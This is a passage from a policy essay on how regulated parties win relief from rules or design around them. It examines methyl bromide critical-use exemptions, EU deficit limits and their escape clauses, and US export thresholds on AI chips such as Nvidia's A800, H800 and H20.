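The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of specialists from about a dozen countries, reviews every condition except market disruption, which the nominating government judges for itself. The committee can ask for more information or recommend, by consensus, the full amount or a smaller one. The presidential exemptions from American air limits had no such review.

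The committee could reject a grower's estimate of how much gas a field needed. Its parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, sets out the standard assumptions in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). Growers should mix methyl bromide with the fumigant chloropicrin, cover the soil with plastic film that holds the gas in, and treat only the strips where they plant. The next table applies these assumptions to an invented request for 100 hectares of strawberries.

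| Method | Methyl bromide per square metre | Area treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure gas under ordinary plastic | 39.2 g | 100 ha | 39.2 tonnes |
| Half methyl bromide, half chloropicrin | 20 g | 100 ha | 20 tonnes |
| The same mixture at a lower dose, under barrier film | 12.5 g | 100 ha | 12.5 tonnes |
| The same, in planting strips only | 12.5 g | 67 ha | 8.4 tonnes |

The grower still fumigates with methyl bromide but uses 79 per cent less of it. The committee made exceptions where, for example, local law prohibited the film or the mixture. Otherwise, a government that wanted a higher dose had to justify it.

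Committee members must disclose their interests. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2026) published their declarations, including one from co-chair Ian Porter, an Australian professor who has led research on alternatives to methyl bromide. Someone with that background may be too optimistic about substitutes but is also hard to mislead about them.

### Twenty years of approvals

The panel's records give the following amounts in tonnes.

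| Year of use | Requested by the United States | Approved for the United States | Approved for all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 16,050 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 9,161 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 611 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 745 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 658 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 290 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
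| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The total rose in 2015 because the ban took effect in developing countries that year and three of them obtained exemptions. The last American critical uses, in 2016, were growing strawberries in California and producing dry-cured pork, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. The final exemption, for 2025, went to a strawberry nursery in Canada. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) records no new requests in 2026.

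### American requests and American stocks

At first, the system looked likely to fail. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States asked for 39 per cent of its historical baseline and received 37 per cent. That amount was more than all other countries received combined. Governments needed two extraordinary meetings to settle the amounts for 2005 and 2006.

American companies also held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in storage in 2004. That was more than the country's whole exemption for 2005, and the rules allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient. The United States nevertheless produced or imported another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005.

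There was a case for some new production because, as the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel points out, private companies own the stocks and may not offer them to critical users. They may be holding gas for emergencies, customers abroad or uses the ban does not cover. But these reasons do not show that the United States needed to add 7,613 tonnes, and the official accounts made the question hard to settle. The accounts showed 443 tonnes left at the end of 2005, which was only the year's new supply minus the 7,170 tonnes used, whereas American companies' total inventory for 2005 was 9,974 tonnes.

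Governments responded by separating permission to use the gas from permission to make it. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9*, which covered 2006 and 2007, a country whose exemption exceeded its production limit had to take the difference from stocks. If a country had an exemption of 100 tonnes and a production limit of 80, for example, its users would have to get 20 tonnes from stocks. The EPA (2006) issued one set of allowances for new gas and another for stocks.

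The fall in approved tonnage in the table above probably exaggerates how fast growers switched to alternatives in the early years, because some may have used stocks made before the ban.

### Why the requests fell

The committee's cuts explain only part of the decline. Between 2005 and 2013, governments approved about 88 per cent of the tonnage the United States requested. A cut could have a lasting effect, because the committee used the last approved amount as the baseline for the next request. But if the United States had asked each year for what it received the year before, and governments had cut each request by 12 per cent, its request for 2013 would have been about 3,800 tonnes, rather than the 692 tonnes it actually requested.

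For every year from 2006 to 2017, the United States asked for less than it had received for the year before. The review may also have contributed to this, since a government that expects the committee to reject an excessive dose has little reason to request it. With small refineries, by contrast, generous decisions led to more petitions.

Substitutes helped. The EPA's list of critical uses records that growers and processors of ginger, turf, tobacco, cocoa beans and pistachios no longer needed exemptions. Better plastic films also made other fumigants more effective at lower doses. But the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *DPR Releases Final Findings from State-Funded Fumigant Alternatives Study* describes an independent review that found no single direct substitute for methyl bromide. Growers had not simply switched to something cheaper, since cost and effectiveness were still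 significant barriers long after most had lost access to the gas.

The Canadian nursery, on Prince Edward Island, shows how little the review could achieve when there was no usable substitute. The nursery received 5.261 tonnes of methyl bromide every year from 2011 to 2020. The island's government did not allow growers to use chloropicrin alone because it feared groundwater contamination. Yet the fumigant the nursery was already using was one-third chloropicrin, and well tests since 2015 had found neither chloropicrin nor methyl bromide. The nursery's alternative was to grow plants indoors without soil, but it did not expect to recover the capital cost until 2031.

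Canada's case also showed that governments could overrule the experts. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/9*, on exemptions for 2023, records that Canada asked to depart from the committee's recommendation because of the cost to this single producer. It received 4.65 tonnes, slightly less than the 5.017 it had requested. In the same decision, Canada committed itself to further reductions and South Africa promised not to apply again. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

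Such promises suggest that political pressure mattered, though no one can measure it from the text of a decision. A comparison with Europe is more informative. The European Community's exemption fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to 245 in 2008, and the Community requested none after that. The United States still received 5,356 tonnes for 2008. Both went through the same review, so something else must explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be political will, and part may be local conditions, such as American limits on how much of one rival fumigant growers could use in an area.

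Developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of the uses covered by the ban by their 2015 deadline. The panel attributes this largely to investment projects, many paid for by the treaty's own fund.

The exemption most plausibly shrank because of the yearly review and the substitutes together, and neither would have been enough alone. New methods let growers stop using methyl bromide, and the review made it difficult for a government to keep claiming that those methods did not exist. As with the catalytic converter, those who refused to prepare could not stop others from showing that a substitute worked.

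### The exemption without a cap

The ban has never covered quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Quarantine treatments stop foreign pests from entering a country or spreading within it. Pre-shipment treatments make goods meet official pest rules just before export. Countries must report the amounts, but they do not have to show that no substitute exists, and no international body approves a quantity.

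Reported consumption for these purposes was about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the critical-use exemption for that year. India used 1,706 tonnes and the United States about 1,600. Production rose from 8,026 tonnes in 2023 to 8,935 in 2024. The atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide had been falling but has roughly levelled off since 2019.

The clearest sign that users took the easier route comes from American plant nurseries. The United States is the only country that classes soil treatment for nursery crops as a quarantine use, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. This use reached as much as 1,476 tonnes in 2009, about a third of the country's critical-use exemption that year. The Canadian nursery had to justify about 5 tonnes to an international committee every year, while American nurseries could use far more without doing so. However, the American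 nurseries may never have been in the critical-use system, in which case they avoided the review from the start rather than leaving it.

The quarantine exemption still permits substantial use of methyl bromide in California. The Los Angeles Times' *A pesticide that has been banned for decades is still showing up* (2026) reports that users in the state applied more than 12 million pounds, or about 5,400 tonnes, between 2016 and 2023. Critical uses can account for at most 235 tonnes of that, the amount approved for the whole country in 2016. Much of the gas went into farm soil and nurseries, and in Los Angeles County most of it went into cargo at the ports. Average levels in the air near a Long Beach school downwind of two fumigation sites were twice the state's threshold for long-term health risks.

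Even so, most critical use cannot have been relabelled as quarantine and pre-shipment use. Total quarantine and pre-shipment consumption reported for 2024 was half the critical-use exemption of 2005, and much of it was for treating logs, grain and fruit in international trade, which the critical-use system never covered. This reported consumption has also dropped by about 20 per cent over the past few years.

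Unreported use is harder to rule out. The panel cites surveys that found methyl bromide in sectors with no exemption of either kind, and research that found unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China. It also estimates that unreported stocks may total about 1,000 tonnes. Actual use may therefore have fallen less than the approval figures suggest, although nobody knows how much of the unexplained gas comes from users who once had exemptions.

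Sharp falls in quarantine use have come from national rules rather than the treaty. New Zealand tightened its safety limits for emissions of the gas, which led exporters to capture it after fumigation. Capture doubled the cost of treatment, so stripping the bark from logs became competitive. The country's consumption fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, but part of the reduction came from an arrangement to fumigate logs on arrival in India.

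The panel suggests limiting the exemption to true quarantine uses, because several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment work at least as well and are safer. Many countries still confuse the two categories, so they would first have to work out which of their uses qualify. In the United States, the only producer has said it will stop making methyl bromide at the end of 2026, after which ports and nurseries will depend on stocks and imports.

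## The European Union's deficit limit: escape clauses for governments

European Union law limits how much governments may borrow, so they seek relief for themselves, as they did for their growers under the Montreal Protocol. A government's annual deficit (its spending minus its revenue) may not exceed 3 per cent of gross domestic product, or GDP, the value of what the country produces in a year. Its debt must stay below 60 per cent of GDP or fall towards that level at a satisfactory pace. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced both limits, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines for enforcing them.

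The limits protect the common currency. As von Hagen and Wolff explain in *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (2006), heavy government borrowing puts pressure on a central bank to let inflation rise. Countries that share a currency also share the inflation, so each government has more reason to overspend than it would with a currency of its own. The 3 per cent figure is a rough proxy for that danger. French officials invented it in 1981, when President Mitterrand wanted a simple budget rule. France's deficit was then about 2.6 per cent of GDP, and cutting it to 2 per cent would have been too painful politically.

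### Ministers judging other ministers

The EU enforces the limits in stages. The European Commission, its executive, reports on a suspected breach and can recommend that the Council, where national ministers sit, declare the deficit excessive. The Council then sets a deadline for correcting it. If the government does too little, the Council can declare its measures inadequate, give it formal notice to act and finally impose sanctions. Ministers have to vote at every stage, so none of this happens automatically.

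A government can vote on the steps against other governments, but not on the later steps against itself. Suppose twelve states have one vote each, and a step against any of them needs two-thirds of the other eleven votes, which means eight. If five states are over the limit, four of them can block action against the fifth, because only seven votes remain, and each can expect the same favour in return. In practice, larger countries' votes carry more weight, so they need fewer allies.

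Five countries broke the deficit limit in 2003, including France and Germany. According to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, the Commission had opened the procedure with a report on Germany in November 2002 and one on France in April 2003. Both governments missed their deadlines, and the Commission recommended giving them notice, the last step before sanctions. On 25 November 2003 its recommendations failed to win the required majority. Ministers instead adopted "conclusions" that put both procedures on hold and relied on the two governments' promises to correct their deficits.

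The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions in its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), because EU law already listed the situations in which the Council could suspend a procedure. Ministers could not add another or rewrite their earlier demands without a new Commission recommendation. But the court refused to review the failed vote, because without a majority there was no decision to annul.

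Ministers could therefore no longer grant relief by passing an improvised resolution, but they could still grant it by failing to agree. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, noted that the ruling appeared to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines. By 2021, the procedure had existed for nearly three decades without leading to a sanction.

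The size of the two countries probably helped them, although the result would also be explained by how many other governments were in difficulty. Enforcement has also been poor for smaller states. In 2026 the Commission put off a procedure against Slovenia, citing uncertainty, even though its own forecast and the Slovenian government's both showed a deficit above 3 per cent. The European Fiscal Board, an independent body that advises the Commission, criticised the delay, as the Slovenian news site 24ur reports in *Evropski fiskalni odbor kritičen do odločitve Bruslja glede Slovenije*.

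### More clauses after each crisis

After the failed vote, the EU wrote more relief into the rules.

| Year | Relief | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Targets that allow for the economic cycle, and more time to correct a deficit | A weak economy |
| 2015 | Temporary departure from the agreed path towards a sounder budget | Major reforms or public investment |
| 2020–2023 | A general escape clause, which allowed every state to depart from its path | A severe downturn across the EU, in this case the pandemic |
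| 2024 | A separate spending path for each state, over four years or up to seven | Reforms and investment, for the longer period |
| 2025 | A national escape clause for defence spending | Exceptional circumstances outside the state's control |

The 2005 reform made relief fairer but harder to check, because it put more weight on what the deficit would be if the economy were operating normally. That figure depends on an estimate of normal output, which economists often revise years later. Under the 2015 flexibility, governments could qualify by promising reforms, so they controlled whether they met the condition, unlike with ordinary hardship relief. The general escape clause covered every member state and depended on a shock that no government could fake, so it left little room for favouritism.

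Reformers hoped that governments would respect rules better suited to their own circumstances. Researchers at the Fiscal Board's secretariat, writing for VoxEU before the 2024 reform, found that governments had not consistently done so. Under the current rules, each government agrees a limit on the growth of its spending, and the Commission records departures from it in a "control account". Gordo, in *The implementation of the revamped European fiscal rules*, credits the reform with addressing excessive complexity and weak compliance, but warns that the small role of independent fiscal bodies may undermine its credibility.

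### The defence clause

In March 2025 the Commission invited governments to use the national escape clause together to pay for rearmament. A state applies, the Commission makes a recommendation and the Council decides. Under the legal test in the Council of the EU's *Coordinated activation of the National Escape Clause* (2025), exceptional circumstances outside the state's control must have a major impact on its public finances, and relief must not endanger the sustainability of those finances over the medium term.

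Social Europe's *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* describes the escape clause for defence, which lets a state exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. Payments after 2028 also qualify if the state signed the contract in time. The European Commission (2025) said it would settle the exact amounts only once it had data on actual spending, so that governments could not use the allowance for something else. StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany’s defence spending plans* explains, in Germany's case, that a state will not face an excessive deficit procedure if increased defence spending alone takes its deficit above 3 per cent of GDP.

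The Council approved the first 15 applications on 8 July 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU ministers activate flexibility in EU fiscal rules for Bulgaria*. Germany had to wait because it had not yet submitted its spending plan, Euronews (2025) reported. Austria and Spain also joined, bringing the total to 18. Italy became the nineteenth on 9 November 2026, according to TASR's *EÚ schválila Taliansku doložku pre investície do obrany a energetiky*. France and the Netherlands are not among them.

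For most states, the allowance covers increases in defence spending since 2021, four years before the clause took effect. Poland's defence spending rose from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent of GDP between 2021 and 2024, which uses 1.3 of the 1.5 points allowed. Estonia's rise of 1.7 points exceeds the cap. Because of the early baseline, governments get relief for decisions they had already made, which weakens the case that they needed it to act. But the early baseline also avoids penalising governments that acted first, as a postponed emission deadline would have penalised Ford.

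In June 2026, after war in the Middle East caused an energy shock, the Commission announced that it would extend the clause to measures that reduce dependence on fossil fuels. The limit for these measures is 0.3 per cent of GDP a year and 0.6 per cent in total from 2026 to 2028. According to *EU extends defense fiscal flexibility to energy investments* (Çakırtekin, 2026), Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that the few states already using their whole defence allowance could go above 1.5 per cent after a further assessment. The detailed notice in August kept the overall deviation within 1.5 per cent, according to *European Commission extends flexibility for spending on energy security* (WAM, 2026).

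Italy was an early user of the wider clause. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* reports that Italy must report on its measures twice a year and that the permitted excess will not count against it in the control account. The Commission expects Italy's deficit in 2028 would be 1.1 per cent of GDP higher than on the original path, and its debt 1.3 per cent higher, if it used the full 1.5 per cent. Italy has promised to make up the difference in its next plan, but a government still gives up little while the relief lasts, and its successor may have to make the adjustment.

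In September 2026 the Fiscal Board warned that the energy extension could damage the credibility of the new rules. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, accepted that each exception looks politically reasonable but argued that people judge rules by the accumulated precedents. Income Magazine's *Consiliul Fiscal European* reports that the board found only Bulgaria had faced a new deficit procedure, although results across the EU had fallen short of governments' plans. Bulgaria already had the defence clause, so the clause does not always prevent a procedure.

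In March 2026 the board also criticised the Commission for being too rigid, calling the review of draft budgets too "mechanical", according to Agence Europe's *European Fisal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*. The two complaints are compatible, since an official can apply a formula to routine budgets and still hesitate to act against a clear breach. In November the Commission judged eight of 17 draft budgets for 2027 compliant, including those of France and Italy, and considered Germany and Finland at risk of non-compliance, as The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) reports.

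### How far practice departs from the rules

The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each state's results with four rules, which cover the deficit, the debt, the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle, and spending growth. It ignores legal exceptions, so a government that exceeds a limit with permission counts as non-compliant. It is therefore a useful measure of the gap between the headline rules and practice, but a poor measure of lawbreaking. It also includes hypothetical scores for years before a rule existed or a state joined the EU.

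From 1998 to 2021, member states complied in slightly more than half of all cases. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland complied in at least two-thirds. France and Italy complied in a third or less, as did the smaller Greece and Portugal. Compliance averaged 33 per cent among states with debts above 90 per cent of GDP and 67 per cent among those with debts below 60 per cent.

Compliance with the deficit rule rose in good years, when tax revenue was high, and fell in bad ones, rather than drifting steadily down. In 2007, more than 80 per cent of states met the deficit and debt rules, but far fewer met the rules that adjust for the economic cycle. Shortfalls shrank between 2013 and 2016, when many governments were under a deficit procedure or a rescue programme. The procedure seems to have some effect even without fines. Euro-area governments that drafted a budget while under it cut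 their deficits by an average of 0.46 per cent of GDP.

A small tolerance that the EU introduced in 2011 provides clearer evidence of drift. Officials treated a state as broadly compliant with the cycle-adjusted and spending rules if it missed its target by no more than 0.5 per cent of GDP. The average shortfall among states that missed their targets then moved towards 0.5 per cent. The researchers concluded that governments had begun to use the tolerance systematically, making it in practice part of the target.

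Countries that had independent budget watchdogs before 2011 scored about 20 percentage points higher than those that created them later. *The next decade of the EU's economic governance framework* (Lane, 2026) presents further studies that associate such bodies with less optimistic forecasts and healthier budgets. Careful governments may be more willing to appoint a watchdog, so the watchdogs may not have caused all of these differences.

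### Debt that never appears as a deficit

A government can also comply by moving borrowing to a part of the accounts that the deficit limit does not cover. In simple accounts, debt rises each year by the amount of the deficit. Any other change in debt is a stock-flow adjustment:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit

Suppose a government runs a deficit of €30 billion and borrows another €10 billion to buy shares in a state railway. Its debt rises by €40 billion, but its reported deficit is still €30 billion, because it has exchanged cash for an asset. This accounting is legitimate if the railway can earn a market return. If the money only covers the railway's losses, the government should count it as spending and report a deficit of €40 billion. Statisticians find it hard to tell which case applies.

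Adjustments also have innocent causes, such as exchange-rate changes or the timing of payments, but most of these should cancel out over time. Von Hagen and Wolff studied the EU's then fifteen members from 1980 to 2003 and found that the adjustments often did not cancel out. Germany's debt in 2003 was higher than its past deficits implied by 15 per cent of GDP, and Greece's by 43 per cent. Finland had the largest gap, at 64 per cent, but mainly because it had invested its budget surpluses instead of repaying debt.

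The timing provides better evidence of gaming. Before 1998, when the Stability and Growth Pact began to bind, deficits and adjustments were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. From 1998 to 2003 the correlation was −0.53, so governments with larger adjustments tended to report smaller deficits. A statistical model that allowed for differences between countries and for the previous year's debt growth gave this result:

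| Situation after 1998 | Change in reported deficit for each extra 1% of GDP in adjustments |
|---|---|
| All countries and years | −0.25% of GDP |
| Years with a deficit in which debt was likely to rise by more than 3% of GDP | about −0.6% of GDP |

The second row covers governments that the limit actually constrained. Selecting years of fast-growing debt could create a false pattern, because debt can grow fast through either a large deficit or a large adjustment. But the same selection showed no such pattern before 1998. The results also held when von Hagen and Wolff left out France and Germany, or Finland and other countries with large surpluses. The main weakness is that the period was only six years long and included the euro's launch.

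Some of this accounting was done openly. In 1995 Germany took over 204 billion marks of debt from the agency that had managed former East German companies. Finance minister Theo Waigel objected to counting it in the deficit, and the EU's statistical office accepted his view. The 2024 rules partly address the problem, since each state's permitted spending path now takes into account forecasts of stock-flow adjustments, which are changes in debt that the deficit doesn't explain.

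### Is there a cluster just below 3 per cent?

If governments managed their budgets mainly to stay within the limit, many reported deficits should fall just below 3 per cent. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, looked for such a cluster in data on EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. There were too few countries for the usual smooth-curve method, so they compared deficits under the limit with deficits in countries and years without it. They gave more weight to the cases without the limit that most resembled states about to adopt it.

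They found an excess of about 20 per cent, but it was spread between a deficit of 4.5 per cent and a surplus of 3.5 per cent, which is much too wide a range to show that governments aimed for a deficit of 2.9 per cent. More than four-fifths of the excess came from a reduction in very large deficits. On average the limit improved budgets by 1.5 per cent of GDP, and it seems to have restrained even governments that broke it.

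This study is the best evidence that the limit did some good, but many countries adopted the limit when they joined the EU, so membership itself may have changed their budgets. The study also uses reported deficits, which leave out the borrowing that von Hagen and Wolff found elsewhere in the accounts.

### Would a rule without relief have worked better?

Defenders of flexibility argue that a rigid limit makes recessions worse. Suppose a country has a deficit of 2.5 per cent of GDP when its output falls by 2 per cent. Tax revenue drops and unemployment payments rise, which takes the deficit to 3.5 per cent. To return to the 3 per cent limit, the government has to lower the deficit by 0.5 per cent of GDP. If each euro of cuts reduces output by one euro, and each euro of lost output costs the budget 50 cents, then each euro of cuts lowers the deficit by only 50 cents. The government therefore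 has to cut 1 per cent of GDP, which reduces output by another 1 per cent.

The accounting study supports this argument indirectly. After 1998, stock-flow adjustments offset most of the cyclical part of the deficit, so governments seem to have hidden borrowing mainly when complying would have hurt most. But the limit did not always prevent governments from supporting a weak economy. Caselli and Wingender cite earlier research which found that deliberate budget decisions offset the economic cycle better under the currency union than before. States that complied more often with the budget rules also cut spending in a slump or increased it in a boom in fewer years, perhaps because they had saved enough to borrow later.

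The second argument for relief is that governments would have ignored a rule that offered none. The 2003 vote supports this, since ministers abandoned the procedure when the existing exceptions did not fit, as the escape-clause model would predict. But that model also requires governments to give something up when they use the relief. The defence clause has a cap and an end date, and its users must still repay what they borrow. France's absence from the list may mean that a heavily indebted government worries more about its lenders than about the Commission.

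### Governments and firms

The accounting result should carry over well to firms. A rule that limits one figure encourages those it covers to shift activity into figures it doesn't limit. American states with limits on their own borrowing borrowed through separate public authorities instead, and carmakers did something similar with their laboratory tests. Researchers could detect this shifting in Europe because governments report both deficits and debt, which should move together. A regulator of firms needs a similar second figure, preferably one that the firm cannot adjust along with the first.

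The evidence about enforcement applies less well to firms. EU governments vote on penalties for each other, which competing firms do not do. A regulator can also take a company's product off the market or revoke its licence, whereas the EU cannot close a government, and fining a state for its deficit makes the deficit larger. Regulators would therefore probably treat an ordinary firm less leniently than the EU has treated governments. The EU's record may be a better guide to how they would treat a very large firm, because the American judges in 1973 also regarded closing the car industry as unthinkable.

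A state's hardship is also easier to verify than a firm's. Statisticians measure recessions, and everyone can see a war, but a firm's difficulties appear mainly in accounts that it prepares itself. An escape clause like the one used in the pandemic would suit an industry hit by a common shock that outsiders can measure, such as the loss of a major supplier. It would be much less useful for judging one company's claim that it cannot afford to comply.

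## Export limits on AI chips: products built to the threshold, and licences

European governments moved borrowing into accounts that the deficit limit did not cover. Chip designers can do something similar, because an export rule limits only some of the properties that make a chip useful for AI.

The United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. AI companies train their largest models on thousands of these chips working together. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens.

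Chips that reach the bureau's limits need an export licence, but chips below them usually do not. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by making products for China that stayed just below the limits. Nvidia announced that this was its aim, whereas researchers had to infer from a cluster of car weights that Japanese manufacturers were aiming at a threshold.

### Why the A100 needed a licence and the A800 did not

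The 2022 rule covered chips that reached both of these limits:

- **Computing:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, come to 4,800 or more.
- **Data transfer:** the chip can exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

A chip can do more operations per second if it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Multiplying the speed by the length of the numbers in bits corrects for this, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. Chipmakers also advertise higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but the rule ignored those higher speeds.

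Nvidia's specifications for the A100, a chip it launched in 2020, give 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Its computing score was therefore:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was 4 per cent over the first limit and exactly at the second. Exporting it to China required a licence, which the bureau would refuse by default.

In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia could not have avoided the licence requirement with a software setting that customers could reverse, because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed.

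Nvidia then did the same with its next chip, the H100, which scores 15,832. The Chinese version, the H800, kept that score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The rule therefore allowed exports of the H800, which has three times the computing power of the A100 that it blocked.

The bureau had reason to limit data transfer, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and slow links delay the training. But the delay can be small. Suppose each step of training takes 8 seconds of calculation and, at the A100's speed, 2 seconds of data exchange. At the A800's speed the exchange takes 3 seconds, so the step takes 11 seconds instead of 10. In this example, cutting the link speed by a third makes training take only 10 per cent longer, or less if the chip can calculate and exchange data at the same time.

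### The limits of 2023 and the H20

In October 2023 the bureau tightened the rule. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the limit on data transfer, the one that Nvidia had designed around, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The computing score became "total processing performance" (TPP), and the bureau added a second measure:

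TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

(The area leaves out circuits with older types of transistor.)

The density limit stops buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres has a TPP of 4,800, and so a density of 6. A manufacturer could split the design into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each. Each would be far below the main limit, but its density would still be 6. To avoid the licence requirement, the manufacturer would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

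The rule sorted data-centre chips as follows.

| Treatment for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence needed | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to the bureau may be enough | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Notice to the bureau may be enough | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| No licence under this rule | Anything else | Anything else |

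In the middle tier, exporters could use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which required them to tell the bureau about a planned sale and gave officials 25 days to object. The exception did not cover military buyers. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for video games, were outside the limits if their TPP was below 4,800, and exporters could use the exception for those above it. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" for chips that stay under the main limit but defeat the rule's purpose.

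A zone like this is a sensible response to bunching, because officials can examine products just below the main limit. But the zone has its own lower edge, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below it. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications and, for the versions made for China, figures from the trade press.

| Chip | TPP | Data transfer (GB per second) | Performance density | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
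|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

If the H20 had been 2 per cent faster, its TPP would have passed 2,400 and Nvidia would have had to notify the bureau. Nvidia also gave the H20 the full transfer speed of the H100, since the rule no longer limited transfer speed.

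The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, a serious handicap for training. It was much better suited to running a finished model. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can produce text. Neither version of the rule limited memory speed, and the H20 could read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. At those speeds, the H20 can read a model that fills 70 gigabytes at most 57 times a second, and the H100 at most 48 times. With many users at once, computing power matters more and the H100 regains its advantage.

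### Gaming or compliance?

Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's clear test for exports and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. This was legally correct. Before setting the thresholds, the bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees, through which it hears from industry.

Officials saw the redesigns as evasion. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit and the chip still enabled AI, she would restrict its export the next day. That threat weakens the main advantage of a threshold, which is that companies can rely on the published number. The notice procedure is fairer because it gives the exporter an answer within 25 days.

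A lawful product can still be a case of gaming if it lowers the measured quantity but leaves the danger much the same. The best public evidence on this point comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek stated that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. V3 scored close to leading American models of the time on many standard tests. DeepSeek's engineers had arranged the work to reduce traffic between chips, so the limit did hinder them, but skilled programmers could overcome much of the handicap.

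This is one company's account. Its figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments, and it doesn't show how much faster the work would have gone on H100s. Still, it supports the bureau's judgement that the A800 and H800 preserved most of the capability the rule was meant to deny. The H20 is harder to judge, because Nvidia gave up most of the computing power that training needs, which served the rule's stated purpose, but kept the features that matter for running models, which the rule had failed to cover.

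Each tightening of the rule also gave Chinese buyers a reason to buy before it took effect. When exporters asked for more time to adapt to new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. Carmakers can use extra time to improve their engines, but in export control it also helps the buyers the rule targets.

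### Licences as waivers

An export licence works as a waiver for a chip over the limit. The 2023 rule kept the presumption of denial for China. The bureau presumed approval for many other destinations, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

The bureau can also approve a buyer in advance, so that sellers do not need a licence for each shipment. It extended this "validated end-user" programme to data centres in 2024 but abolished the data-centre version in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The general programme continues. The rule that abolished the data-centre version also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025. The bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, so companies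 had 18 months of relief before the text changed.

Outsiders can do little to check individual licensing decisions. When a commenter asked the bureau to include pending applications and licence conditions in any figures it published, the bureau answered that the law requires it to keep much licensing information confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest. This confidentiality is meant to protect business secrets, but it also prevents rival companies from seeing whether officials treat similar applications alike.

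This matters because a licence can be granted on technical criteria or as part of a bargain. Under technical criteria, any company whose chip and buyer meet published conditions can expect to get a licence. In a bargain, the company gets one by giving officials something that does not reduce the risk.

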